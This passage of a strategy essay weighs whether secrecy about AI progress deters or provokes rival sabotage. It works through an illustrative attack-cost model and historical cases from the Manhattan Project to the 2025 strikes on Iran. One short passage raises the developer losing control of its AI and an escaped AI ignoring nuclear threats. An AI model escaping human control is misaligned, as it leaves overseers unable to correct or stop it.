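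Whether secrecy has this effect depends on how the rival interprets it. A rival should raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 if it thinks a developer heading for a decisive advantage is three and a half times as likely to be secretive as one that is not. If the developer has always been equally secretive about everything, the rival learns little from its secrecy and should barely change *p*.

Partial uncertainty normally hides progress, weak points and the likely response at the same time, so deterrence depends on the combined effect. If it doubled *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, cut *s* to 0.4 and raised *r* to 0.75, the expected gain would rise from 21 to 24 and the expected cost from 32 to 47, leaving the rival further from attacking. The danger is that the developer hides its progress but not its weak points, which would alarm the rival without making the attack any harder.

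### Why doubt alone is not enough

More doubt deters a rival only if it changes the rival's estimates or the rival dislikes risk. A rival that is certain *s* is 0.7 has the same expected gain as one that thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely.

One exception is when the most dangerous projects are also the best protected. Suppose the rival thinks the project is equally likely to be at an early stage (*p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.9) or an advanced one (*p* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5). The averages are still 0.6 and 0.7, but the expected gain falls from 42 to 36 because the attack is more likely to work when the project is less dangerous.

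A state also can't depend on a rival's dislike of risk to prevent sabotage. Mueller says that leaders generally avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. But doing nothing is also risky for a rival that expects to lose its independence, and Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation.

### Cheap and covert attacks

Missile strikes are the easiest kind of sabotage to deter because they are expensive and everyone can see who launched them. Suppose the rival considers a covert cyberattack instead. It thinks the developer has only a 10% chance of identifying it as the attacker and retaliating. It estimates that retaliation would cost 20 and the operation itself would cost 1, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3. With *p* at 0.6, the attack is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of success.

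Uncertainty that would deter a missile strike may therefore do nothing to deter hackers. Mueller makes the general point that a rival that would lose almost nothing by attacking has little reason not to try, even when the odds are tiny. Uncertainty about which building matters does not help much against an attacker who gets in through an employee's account, as Hacktron did at OpenAI. To push a cyberattack's chance of success below 5%, the developer would need computer security good enough to keep out a state.

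Hackers can also try repeatedly. Fourteen independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also carried a 10% chance of retaliation, the rival would have a 77% chance of facing retaliation at least once, so even inexpensive attacks are risky if the developer can trace them. Mueller considers better ways of identifying attackers clearly desirable because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

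Secrecy may lower a rival's estimate of *r*. A developer that accuses the rival of sabotaging a hidden project has to admit that the project exists, and may have to reveal what the attack damaged, so the rival may expect the developer to keep quiet.

However, covert attacks usually achieve less. Mueller notes that an attack subtle enough to deny may also have limited effects, and a developer that can restore a saved copy of its model may lose only days or weeks. To erase a one-year lead, a rival would have to repeat such attacks many times or find one that does lasting damage before anyone notices.

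### The option to wait and spy

So far we have considered only two options for the rival, attacking now or never attacking. It can also wait, spy on the project and decide later.

With the starting estimates, attacking now is worth 42 − 32 = 10 more to the rival than doing nothing. Now suppose that its spies could find out for certain whether the project would produce a decisive advantage. In the 40% of cases where it would not, the rival avoids a pointless and costly attack. In the other 60% it attacks with an expected gain of 70 and a cost of 32, leaving 38. Before any allowance for delay, waiting is worth 0.6 × 38 = 22.8. If *q* is the chance that the rival finds out too late to act, waiting is better when

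(1 − *q*) × 22.8 > 10

The rival should therefore wait unless it sees more than a 56% chance of being too late.

Secrecy makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the spies would recognise a dangerous project only half the time but never raise a false alarm. If they found nothing, the rival would lower its estimate of *p* to 0.43 and not attack. Waiting would now be worth only 11.4 before the allowance for delay, and the rival should attack at once if it thought the chance of being too late was above 12%. So a developer that shuts out spies can remove the rival's best reason to wait. If the developer also hides how close it is to finishing, the rival cannot easily rule out that its time to act is already running out.

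Good spying has the opposite effect on a rival that doubt has already deterred. With *s* at 0.4, attacking now would leave the rival 8 worse off than doing nothing. But if its spies confirmed that the project was dangerous, the expected gain would rise to 40, making the attack worthwhile. It would be far more worthwhile if they also found the weak points. Partial uncertainty deters such a rival only as long as its spies fail, and they have many chances to succeed when a project takes years.

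Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied a similar problem in a 2016 model of nuclear proliferation. In the model, one state can only imperfectly observe the progress of another's weapons programme. It has little reason to attack while it believes the programme is far from success, and much more reason once it believes success is near. Since its estimates can be wrong, it may attack too early or too late. Judging progress is harder for AI because it is less clear what counts as success.

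### What RAND's studies find

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") examines similar incentives without a formula, drawing on past power shifts and the history of nuclear proliferation. It concludes that uncertainty about what AGI will be like might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. This fits the rule, in which doubt about progress can raise or lower *p*.

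*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for preventive war. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining a monopoly. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same findings.

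Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors in the later version: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the other state is inevitable. The expected power shift corresponds roughly to *p* and *L*, the effectiveness of preventive action to *s*, and its cost to *r*, *R* and *c*. The fourth factor has no term in the rule, but it affects *L*, because a rival that expects the developer to use its power against it loses more if the developer wins. A developer can hide its facilities from such a rival, but this will not change the rival's view of its intentions.

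According to Clark, the study finds that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. It recommends making AI infrastructure harder to attack, with dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Like Frelinger and Mueller, it relies on resilience to lower *s*. Clark doesn't report any recommendation to hide progress.

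The finding about monopolies also affects which states need protection. A state that already had AGI might be better at sabotage and less afraid of retaliation, which would raise *s* and lower *r* and *R*. Opacity might then matter more to a state that is catching up than to the leader, although most of the debate is about a laggard attacking a leader. The state catching up would also have to hide from a more capable opponent.

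### Delaney's probabilities

Delaney's 70% is the chance that China would become convinced it faced near-total disempowerment, not an estimate of *p*. Once convinced, China would put *p* close to 1. With *p* at 0.9, as in the last row of the table, even an attack with a 40% chance of success is worth making. To deter it, the developer would have to push *s* below 0.36 or make retaliation look more likely as well. Doubt about weak points may therefore fail to deter a convinced rival, even if it would deter an undecided one.

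Delaney gives a 60% chance that a convinced China would seriously delay American AI. In the other 40% of cases, China either holds back or attacks and fails. Delaney's reasons why China might hold back include fear of escalation, hope of catching up quickly by stealing American models, and how far bombing another country's civilian AI projects is outside normal behaviour. Only the fear of escalation has much to do with how unclear the American response would be. The hope of catching up through theft would be weaker if the United States protected its models well.

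The estimates also depend on one another, as Delaney acknowledges. China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate strongly. If Washington expected China to attack and expected to have to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. That last qualification is the closest Delaney's essay comes to recommending secrecy, and it doesn't address whether a state could race in secret.

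### Formal models of preventive war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) makes the best-known formal argument against secrecy. In its model, one state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power quickly, and another can attack before the investment pays off. If the second state can see the investment perfectly, the first does not invest, because it knows that investing would bring an attack, and peace follows. If the investment can stay hidden, the first state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The second state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier abstract published by Monteiro, makes the stronger claim that when a power shift comes from military investment, preventive war requires uncertainty about that investment.

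Under the illustrative figures, an attack can make sense without conclusive evidence. Suppose the rival does not know whether the developer is racing, and the starting estimates apply only if it is. The expected gain from attacking is then 42 multiplied by the chance that the developer is racing. Attacking is worthwhile if that chance is above 76%, so the rival could reasonably attack while still believing there was almost a one in four chance that the developer was not racing.

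This is a serious problem for near-complete secrecy, under which the rival cannot tell whether there is a race. It is less serious for partial uncertainty, because the rival already knows that a large project exists, though not how dangerous it is. In the model, transparency keeps the peace by making the developer give up, which is little help to a developer determined to win. Much American investment in AI also comes from private companies, so a threat against the government may not stop it. Debs and Monteiro note that scholars consider large, rapid power shifts from economic growth enough to cause preventive wars, and AI also partly resembles that case.

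In other models, uncertainty makes war less likely. In many accounts of preventive war, a declining state fights while it still can because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that these accounts assume states know how power will shift. States in its model must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. War can still happen for the same reason, but the paper finds that models without this uncertainty predict too much of it.

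The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A rival has a reason to attack early if it suspects a secret bid for dominance, but a reason to hold back if it can't tell how much power AI will eventually bring. Secrecy creates the suspicion, while much of the uncertainty about AI's power exists anyway, because even the developer doesn't know what its AI will be able to do. Uncertainty therefore restrains rivals somewhat even if the developer hides nothing, and hiding more may mainly make them more suspicious.

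The rival may also be unsure what the developer wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. The declining state can respond with limited containment, short of war. Containment reduces what the rising state could gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes a more believable sign of good intentions. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. American restrictions on chip sales to China could be seen as containment of this kind. The developer therefore has a reason to leave some of its conduct visible, because cooperation can reassure a rival only if the rival sees it.

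None of these models was built for AI, and none includes an attacker that can choose between missiles and a nearly free cyberattack. They are more useful for identifying which uncertainties are dangerous than for estimating how likely an attack is.

### Whether nuclear weapons already deter sabotage

Some of this effort may be unnecessary if nuclear weapons already prevent the outcome that the rival fears. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that they do. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a conflict between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

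To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the target could add decoys, move its weapons at random or hide some of them abroad. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a large enough military advantage to justify panic or pre-emptive attacks.

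Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make a similar case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines at sea would have only a 60% chance of finding them all. Winter-Levy doubts that a leader would stake everything on an untested system, even one that was supposed to be certain to work.

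If the rival accepts this reasoning, it will lower its estimate of *p*. Below 0.46, the missile strikes in the example are no longer worthwhile, even if the developer hides nothing. But the covert cyberattack is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.04, so a rival could still have reason to hack the project even if it thought Fearon was almost certainly right.

The rival also fears that the developer could lose control of its AI, and the rival's own nuclear weapons offer little reassurance about that. An escaped AI might not respond to nuclear threats as a government would. Fearon says he has no considered view on dangers of this kind.

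Winter-Levy adds that the outcome depends on whether states can adapt their nuclear forces as fast as AI improves. New sensors across the oceans or a new missile shield would be visible, giving other states time to respond. But a sudden improvement in how a state analyses the intelligence it already collects might go unnoticed, so a rival could no longer be sure that its submarines were safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so states will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Like Mueller, they warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could lead to an attack. The more a developer hides about its AI, the harder it is for a rival to dismiss such fears.

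The developer's own nuclear weapons also protect it, by making an attack more dangerous for the attacker. Mueller thinks that American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage large attacks on the country's infrastructure, and that much the same is true of China's. But he is certain that some attacks would be too limited or too ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. Corrupting a training run would be an attack of this kind.

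Opacity therefore probably adds the most deterrence against attacks between these extremes, such as an explosion at a substation or the open destruction of a single data centre. The rival needs to know where to strike, and the developer may be able to hide that. Such attacks are also serious enough that the developer might retaliate with conventional force, but not so serious that the rival can be sure it would.

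## What weapons programmes show about secrecy and doubt

The figures in the attack rule are invented, but governments have faced the same kind of decision. Several times, a state has had to choose between attacking another country's weapons programme and living with it, while knowing little about how advanced it was. Historians can now read many of the records. In the six cases below, the developer is the state that built the weapons, or tried to, and the rival is the state that might have attacked. The cases cannot show how often secrecy succeeds, because nobody can study a programme that is still hidden.

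### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The American public learned of it only after the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. A few leaders of Congress knew what the money was for, but Harry Truman didn't, even though he ran the Senate committee that investigated war spending. He got his first full briefing after he became president, less than four months before Hiroshima.

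The secrecy worked against Germany. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it. But it failed against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, later described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of it. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, argues that the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because of this espionage.

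Moscow did not use what it knew to sabotage the project. The United States was its ally at the time, and Moscow probably gained more by leaving the project alone and collecting its secrets.

The Allies knew little about the German nuclear programme when they sabotaged it. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork heavy-water plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked it that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in February 1944. Germany had decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies did not find good evidence of this until late 1944. Doubt about German progress was a reason to attack, because the Allies were already at war and sabotage added little risk.

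After the war, American intelligence made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet progress. In July 1949 it estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely be ready in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive debris from the test. Some senior officials still did not believe it until they saw more evidence. The underestimate may have protected the Soviet programme, because a government that thinks it has four years left is under little pressure to attack.

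### Biological weapons in civilian laboratories

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this partly to a Soviet belief that the United States would cheat too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

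Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons, but the programme left little physical evidence. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and none of it is as large or distinctive as a uranium enrichment plant. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what was in the tanks. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

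The scale of the programme became known only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and revealed much of what was still unknown. By the time Pasechnik defected, Biopreparat had hidden its main purpose for about sixteen years, though it employed far more people than a frontier AI laboratory does. It could do so partly because Soviet scientists were not free to travel, change employers or talk to journalists.

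The case is weak evidence about deterrence, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal already ruled out an attack and weapons that nobody knew about could not deter anyone. It is more useful as evidence about concealment. Inspectors who can see a pharmaceutical plant but not its purpose have much the same problem as an analyst who can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

### Israel's open secret

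Israel began to build a nuclear reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help. The United States identified the site in 1960, and Israel said it was for peaceful research. American scientists visited several times during the 1960s without finding proof of a weapons programme, partly because Israel hid the underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel. But *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (Cohen, 2020) describes how Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met senior Israeli officials in January 1965 and came away almost certain that Israel had begun to build a bomb.

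By 1969, officials across the US government thought that Israel either had nuclear weapons or was about to get them. The Washington Times (2009) reports that in July Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him to expect ten Israeli missiles with nuclear warheads by the end of 1970. *President Nixon Overrode Near Consensus of Senior U.S. Officials* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) shows that most of Nixon's senior officials saw this as a serious threat. They debated whether to pressure Israel, perhaps by delaying the Phantom fighter jets it had bought, but Nixon decided against a confrontation.

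Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, settled the matter at a private meeting that September. No document sets out what they agreed, but Avner Cohen, the leading historian of the Israeli programme, has reconstructed it from later records, including those used in Cohen and Burr (2006), *Israel crosses the threshold*. By his account, Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor admit to having one. In return, the United States would tolerate the bomb, stop pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and end the visits to Dimona.

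Cohen calls the resulting policy nuclear opacity, or *amimut* in Hebrew. The term has a narrower meaning here than in the AI debate. Almost everyone believes that Israel has nuclear weapons, but its government does not confirm it. Because the policy requires only that Israel not confirm the weapons, it survived in 1986 when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs of the plant. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, calls the weapons the world's worst-kept secret and notes that American officials still go along with the policy.

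Israel's silence about its bomb mattered because an announcement would have forced other governments to respond. The United States might have had to punish Israel, and Arab governments would have faced pressure to build their own bomb. Opacity has a mixed record of preventing attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in October 1973, and Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel in 1991. Fear of the Israeli bomb may have restrained the attackers, since Egypt and Syria limited their aims and Iraq's missiles carried conventional warheads. But Egypt and Syria also lacked the strength to do much more.

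Israel could not have managed this without American help. Some of its supporters now think the policy no longer serves its purpose. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2009) argues that secrecy makes Israel look as if it has something to be ashamed of.

### Why the United States did not attack China in 1964

In January 1955 China secretly decided to build a nuclear bomb. Even inside the programme, people referred to the main sites by code names such as Plant 404. Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that by the end of 1960 American analysts were sure the programme existed. They had to guess at its progress, because the sites were so far inland that spy planes had trouble reaching them, and satellites photographed China only occasionally.

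The analysts' worst mistake was expecting China to use plutonium in its first test, as earlier nuclear powers had, so they watched a reactor at Baotou that could produce it. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that the Americans had photographed in 1959 but believed was unfinished. The plant produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January 1964.

As a result, the predictions went wrong even when the photographs were good. In August 1964 satellite images showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, and analysts judged that the site could be ready within two months. They still expected no test before 1965, because they thought China did not have enough plutonium. On 15 October the CIA's scientists accepted that a test could come at any time, but predicted one within six to eight months. China exploded its first bomb the next day. Human sources had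 been more accurate. One agent reported that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October.

President Kennedy had considered stopping the programme by force. His arms control director recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. Under Lyndon Johnson, a State Department official named Robert Johnson studied four ways to do it: an American air raid, a raid by Taiwan's air force, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute drop of about 100 Taiwanese commandos. His study, which he finished in April 1964, found serious problems with all of them:

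- The United States might not have found all the important sites.
- A successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

He also thought the bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far weaker than the United States and would act cautiously. Others disagreed. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes a Pentagon report warning that by 1980 a serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans.

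On 15 September 1964 Johnson's top advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and the president agreed. They still hoped the Soviet Union might join in some action against China, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Burr and Richelson also mention the presidential election, then weeks away, in which Johnson was running as the peace candidate.

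Doubt about the targets was therefore one of several reasons for restraint, and it was well founded. Robert Johnson thought commandos might be able to destroy Baotou, but a raid there would have missed the plant that made the fuel for the first bomb. His low estimate of the danger probably mattered at least as much as doubt about the targets. He thought the United States had little to lose from a Chinese bomb, so under the attack rule even a good chance of success would not justify an attack. A rival that expects superintelligence to end its independence would not have that reason to hold back.

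### The Soviet threats of 1969

China's first nuclear weapons did not immediately protect it. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how the Soviet Union then combined offers of talks with hints that it might use nuclear weapons against China's nuclear sites. China dismissed the first threats but began to take them seriously in late August, when the director of the CIA told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. China agreed to talks, but its leaders feared the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in the country's history.

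China then had only a few bombers and missiles, which were easy to destroy. A former Soviet intelligence officer later said that Moscow had not feared them. Soviet commanders seem to have worried instead about China's enormous population and army. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told a colleague that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. It is still uncertain whether the Soviet Union ever meant to carry out its threats.

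### First-strike uncertainty

By the mid-1970s China's nuclear weapons had begun to worry both superpowers, although it still had very few. The Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang attributes this to first-strike uncertainty, a term he takes from Devin Hagerty. It is the chance that a state trying to destroy all of another's nuclear weapons will miss some and suffer retaliation. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) asks how much of this uncertainty is enough to deter an attack, whereas Cold War strategists usually asked how many weapons were needed.

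A small force can create a great deal. If an attacker has an independent chance *k* of destroying each of *n* missiles, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − *k*^*n*

In the mid-1970s China had about 25 DF-3 missiles, which it could move by road and hide. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each one would still face a 72% chance that at least one survived. With a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survived would be 22%. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, used to say that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union. To get the chance of a missile surviving below 5%, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

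The formula makes the defender look safer than it is, because the chances are not really independent. China kept its missiles in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker that found one garrison might destroy many missiles at once. The DF-3 also needed several supporting trucks and, at first, at least four hours of preparation before launch. Even so, American intelligence concluded in 1974 that concealment and mobility had given China a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. A Russian military expert later said that China's nuclear forces became substantial that same year. Wu finds this threshold surprisingly low. A stronger state is tempted to attack a rival below the threshold while it still can, as the Soviet Union was in 1969.

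China's own leaders did not trust these missiles until about 1984. For years the units that operated them could not launch them without outside technicians, and in 1978 Deng Xiaoping described the bombs as few and symbolic. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed the missiles but not whether they worked. They assumed the missiles did work, so the superpowers feared them for about ten years before China's leaders considered them reliable.

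Some experts think Wu makes too much of uncertainty. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces in a first strike. Wu replies that they assume perfect intelligence. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher. But he concedes that the United States puts far more effort into finding China's missiles than it put into finding Iraq's. He later calculated, in *Living with Uncertainty*, that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in 1984, 2000 and 2010. He takes this as evidence that China needs very little certainty to feel safe.

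The historical record cannot fully test the idea, because by the time foreign analysts began to take Chinese retaliation seriously, the United States was improving its relations with China and had no wish to attack. Stability is also possible without concealment. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile silos were, and could do so safely because each had so many weapons that enough would survive an attack to retaliate.

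### Iraq

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started running. France had supplied the reactor, which was well known and stood in the open near Baghdad. Israel disagreed with other governments about whether Iraq could or would use it to make a bomb. Eight aircraft destroyed it, and Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

Iraq then secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium, including calutrons, machines built around huge electromagnets. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons, but the United States later abandoned them as inefficient, so Western analysts were not looking for them. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. A defector told the inspectors about the calutrons that summer, and they photographed Iraqis trying to truck the machines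 away. Iraq had hidden most of the programme for nearly ten years and may have been only a few years from a bomb.

Analysts misjudged both the Chinese and Iraqi weapons programmes because they expected each to use a particular method. Outsiders made a similar error when they overestimated how much computation Claude models needed.

Iraq's earlier success at hiding weapons harmed it in 2003. It had secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, without keeping records that could prove it had done so. Saddam Hussein also wanted some doubt to remain. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had been afraid to let Iran see how weak Iraq was. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles, American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles either.

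It is hard to say how much of this doubt Saddam created on purpose. By the end, he was letting inspectors in and denying that he had banned weapons, but few people believed him. Their suspicion did not protect him from invasion. The invading soldiers carried protective suits because their commanders expected a chemical attack and thought the army could cope with it.

### Iran

Iran hid its main enrichment plants, but for a shorter time. An exiled opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second one, inside a mountain at Fordow. From then on, the main uncertainty was about Iran's intentions. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped designing a bomb in 2003 but could start again.

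In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was growing quickly, and by June it had about 440 kg at 60% purity, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel said that Iran could soon build a bomb, and attacked on 13 June. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan nine days later. President Trump said that Gabbard had been wrong.

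The two governments could agree on an attack even if they disagreed about how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. Israel had spent the previous year destroying much of Iran's air defence and weakening its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, so it had less reason to fear retaliation. It may also have thought the opportunity would not last.

The strikes created new doubts. An early American assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran restricted inspections, and outsiders could no longer confirm where its enriched uranium was. This uncertainty did not prevent a second attack, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign.

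### Which doubts held attackers back

The cases differ in what the possible attacker was unsure about and in what it expected to suffer in return.

| Target | Main doubt | Retaliation the attacker expected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1943–44 | Progress | Little beyond the existing war | Sabotage and bombing |
| China, 1963–64 | Progress, and where the key sites were | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
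| China, 1969 | How a war would end | A long guerrilla war | Threats only |
| China, from about 1974 | Whether any missiles would survive | Nuclear strikes on cities or bases | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Intentions and progress | Little | Air raid |
| Iraq, 2003 | Whether weapons existed | Possibly chemical weapons | Invasion |
| Iran, 2025 | Intentions and progress | Missile attacks it could withstand | Air strikes |

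Doubt about progress did not clearly prevent an attack in any of these cases. When governments could not tell how close a programme was to success, they attacked if they thought they could withstand the response. Doubt about whether a strike would destroy every weapon seems to have deterred attacks better, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

The difference comes from how governments fill gaps in their knowledge. Assuming the worst about a developer's ability to retaliate makes them more careful, but assuming the worst about its progress or intentions gives them more reason to attack. China has benefited from the first assumption since the 1970s, but now faces the second as well. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that secrecy about China's growing arsenal has led some American officials to conclude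 that China wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States and has given up its promise never to use them first. According to the paper, both are possible but not necessarily the most likely outcome.

Differences in strength may also explain the pattern. Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them, whereas China was too large to invade or to punish easily. Its strength may have protected it more than secrecy did. The failures of Iraq and Iran may therefore be less relevant to the leading AI developers, the United States and China, than the table suggests.

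### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear test is easy to detect and interpret. After China tested its bomb, senior American officials ruled out an attack unless China first committed some major aggression. The Modern War Institute essay argues that superintelligence will probably have no such moment, and nothing like the radioactive debris that revealed the Soviet test. Governments may recognise it only gradually, after long argument. A rival would then have no clear date after which an attack was pointless, and might keep attacking after the developer was strong enough to retaliate.

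First-strike uncertainty also applies poorly to AI, because it depends on a weapon that can do terrible damage even if only one survives. An unfinished AI project has no such weapon. A rival that wants to delay the project could gain useful time by destroying a third of its chips, without having to find them all. The closest thing to a surviving missile is a hidden copy of the model weights. To end the project for good, a rival would have to find every copy, but the developer would still need enough working chips to use any copy that survived.

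Theft is also more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a model can be copied. Klaus Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet Union time, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. A state that steals a finished model can run it at once if it has the chips. An AI developer therefore has a stronger reason for secrecy than the Manhattan Project had.

Private companies lead AI development, and many of them sell access to their models or give them away, whereas the Manhattan Project had no customers. This makes it almost impossible to hide that an AI industry exists, but easier to hide a secret project inside it, as Biopreparat hid weapons work among its vaccine programmes. An attack on a shared data centre would also cut off hospitals, banks and other customers, perhaps including some in the attacker's own country. A company that has to impress customers and investors would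 find it difficult to be as silent about its progress as Israel is about its nuclear weapons.

The effects of AI may also arrive more slowly than those of the bomb, which changed the military balance as soon as one state had it. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, can take decades to spread through an economy. A rival that expected AI to spread this slowly would think it had time to catch up and would have little reason to attack, but one that expected an intelligence recursion would not be reassured.

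Finally, most of the developers in these cases had no nuclear weapons, or only a few vulnerable ones, when a rival considered attacking them. The United States and China both have large nuclear arsenals. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the only one of the six that began under the protection of such an arsenal, and no rival is known to have planned to bomb it. The raids on Osirak and Fordow are therefore poor guides to the risk of open attack on an AI developer with nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, a deniable attack, is probably a better guide to the kind of sabotage such a developer would face.

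## How secrecy can provoke attack or speed up the race

Secrecy deters a rival that concludes an attack is too unlikely to succeed. But a rival that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know may attack sooner than it would have with better information. Secrecy may also lead a rival that never considers an attack to speed up its own AI development.

### False alarms and missed warnings

In an August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on observability, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a state can make when watching a rival. The first is a false alarm. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The second is a missed warning. American spies might fail to notice a powerful new kind of Chinese model, and China might reach superintelligence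 first.

Secrecy makes a rival more likely both to miss a real bid for dominance and to mistake a harmless expansion for one. Suppose one in ten of a developer's large expansions is a real bid, and the rival's analysts raise the alarm at 80% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless expansions. About 47% of their alarms are then correct. If secrecy changes those rates to 60% and 20%, the analysts miss twice as many real bids, and only 25% of their alarms are correct.

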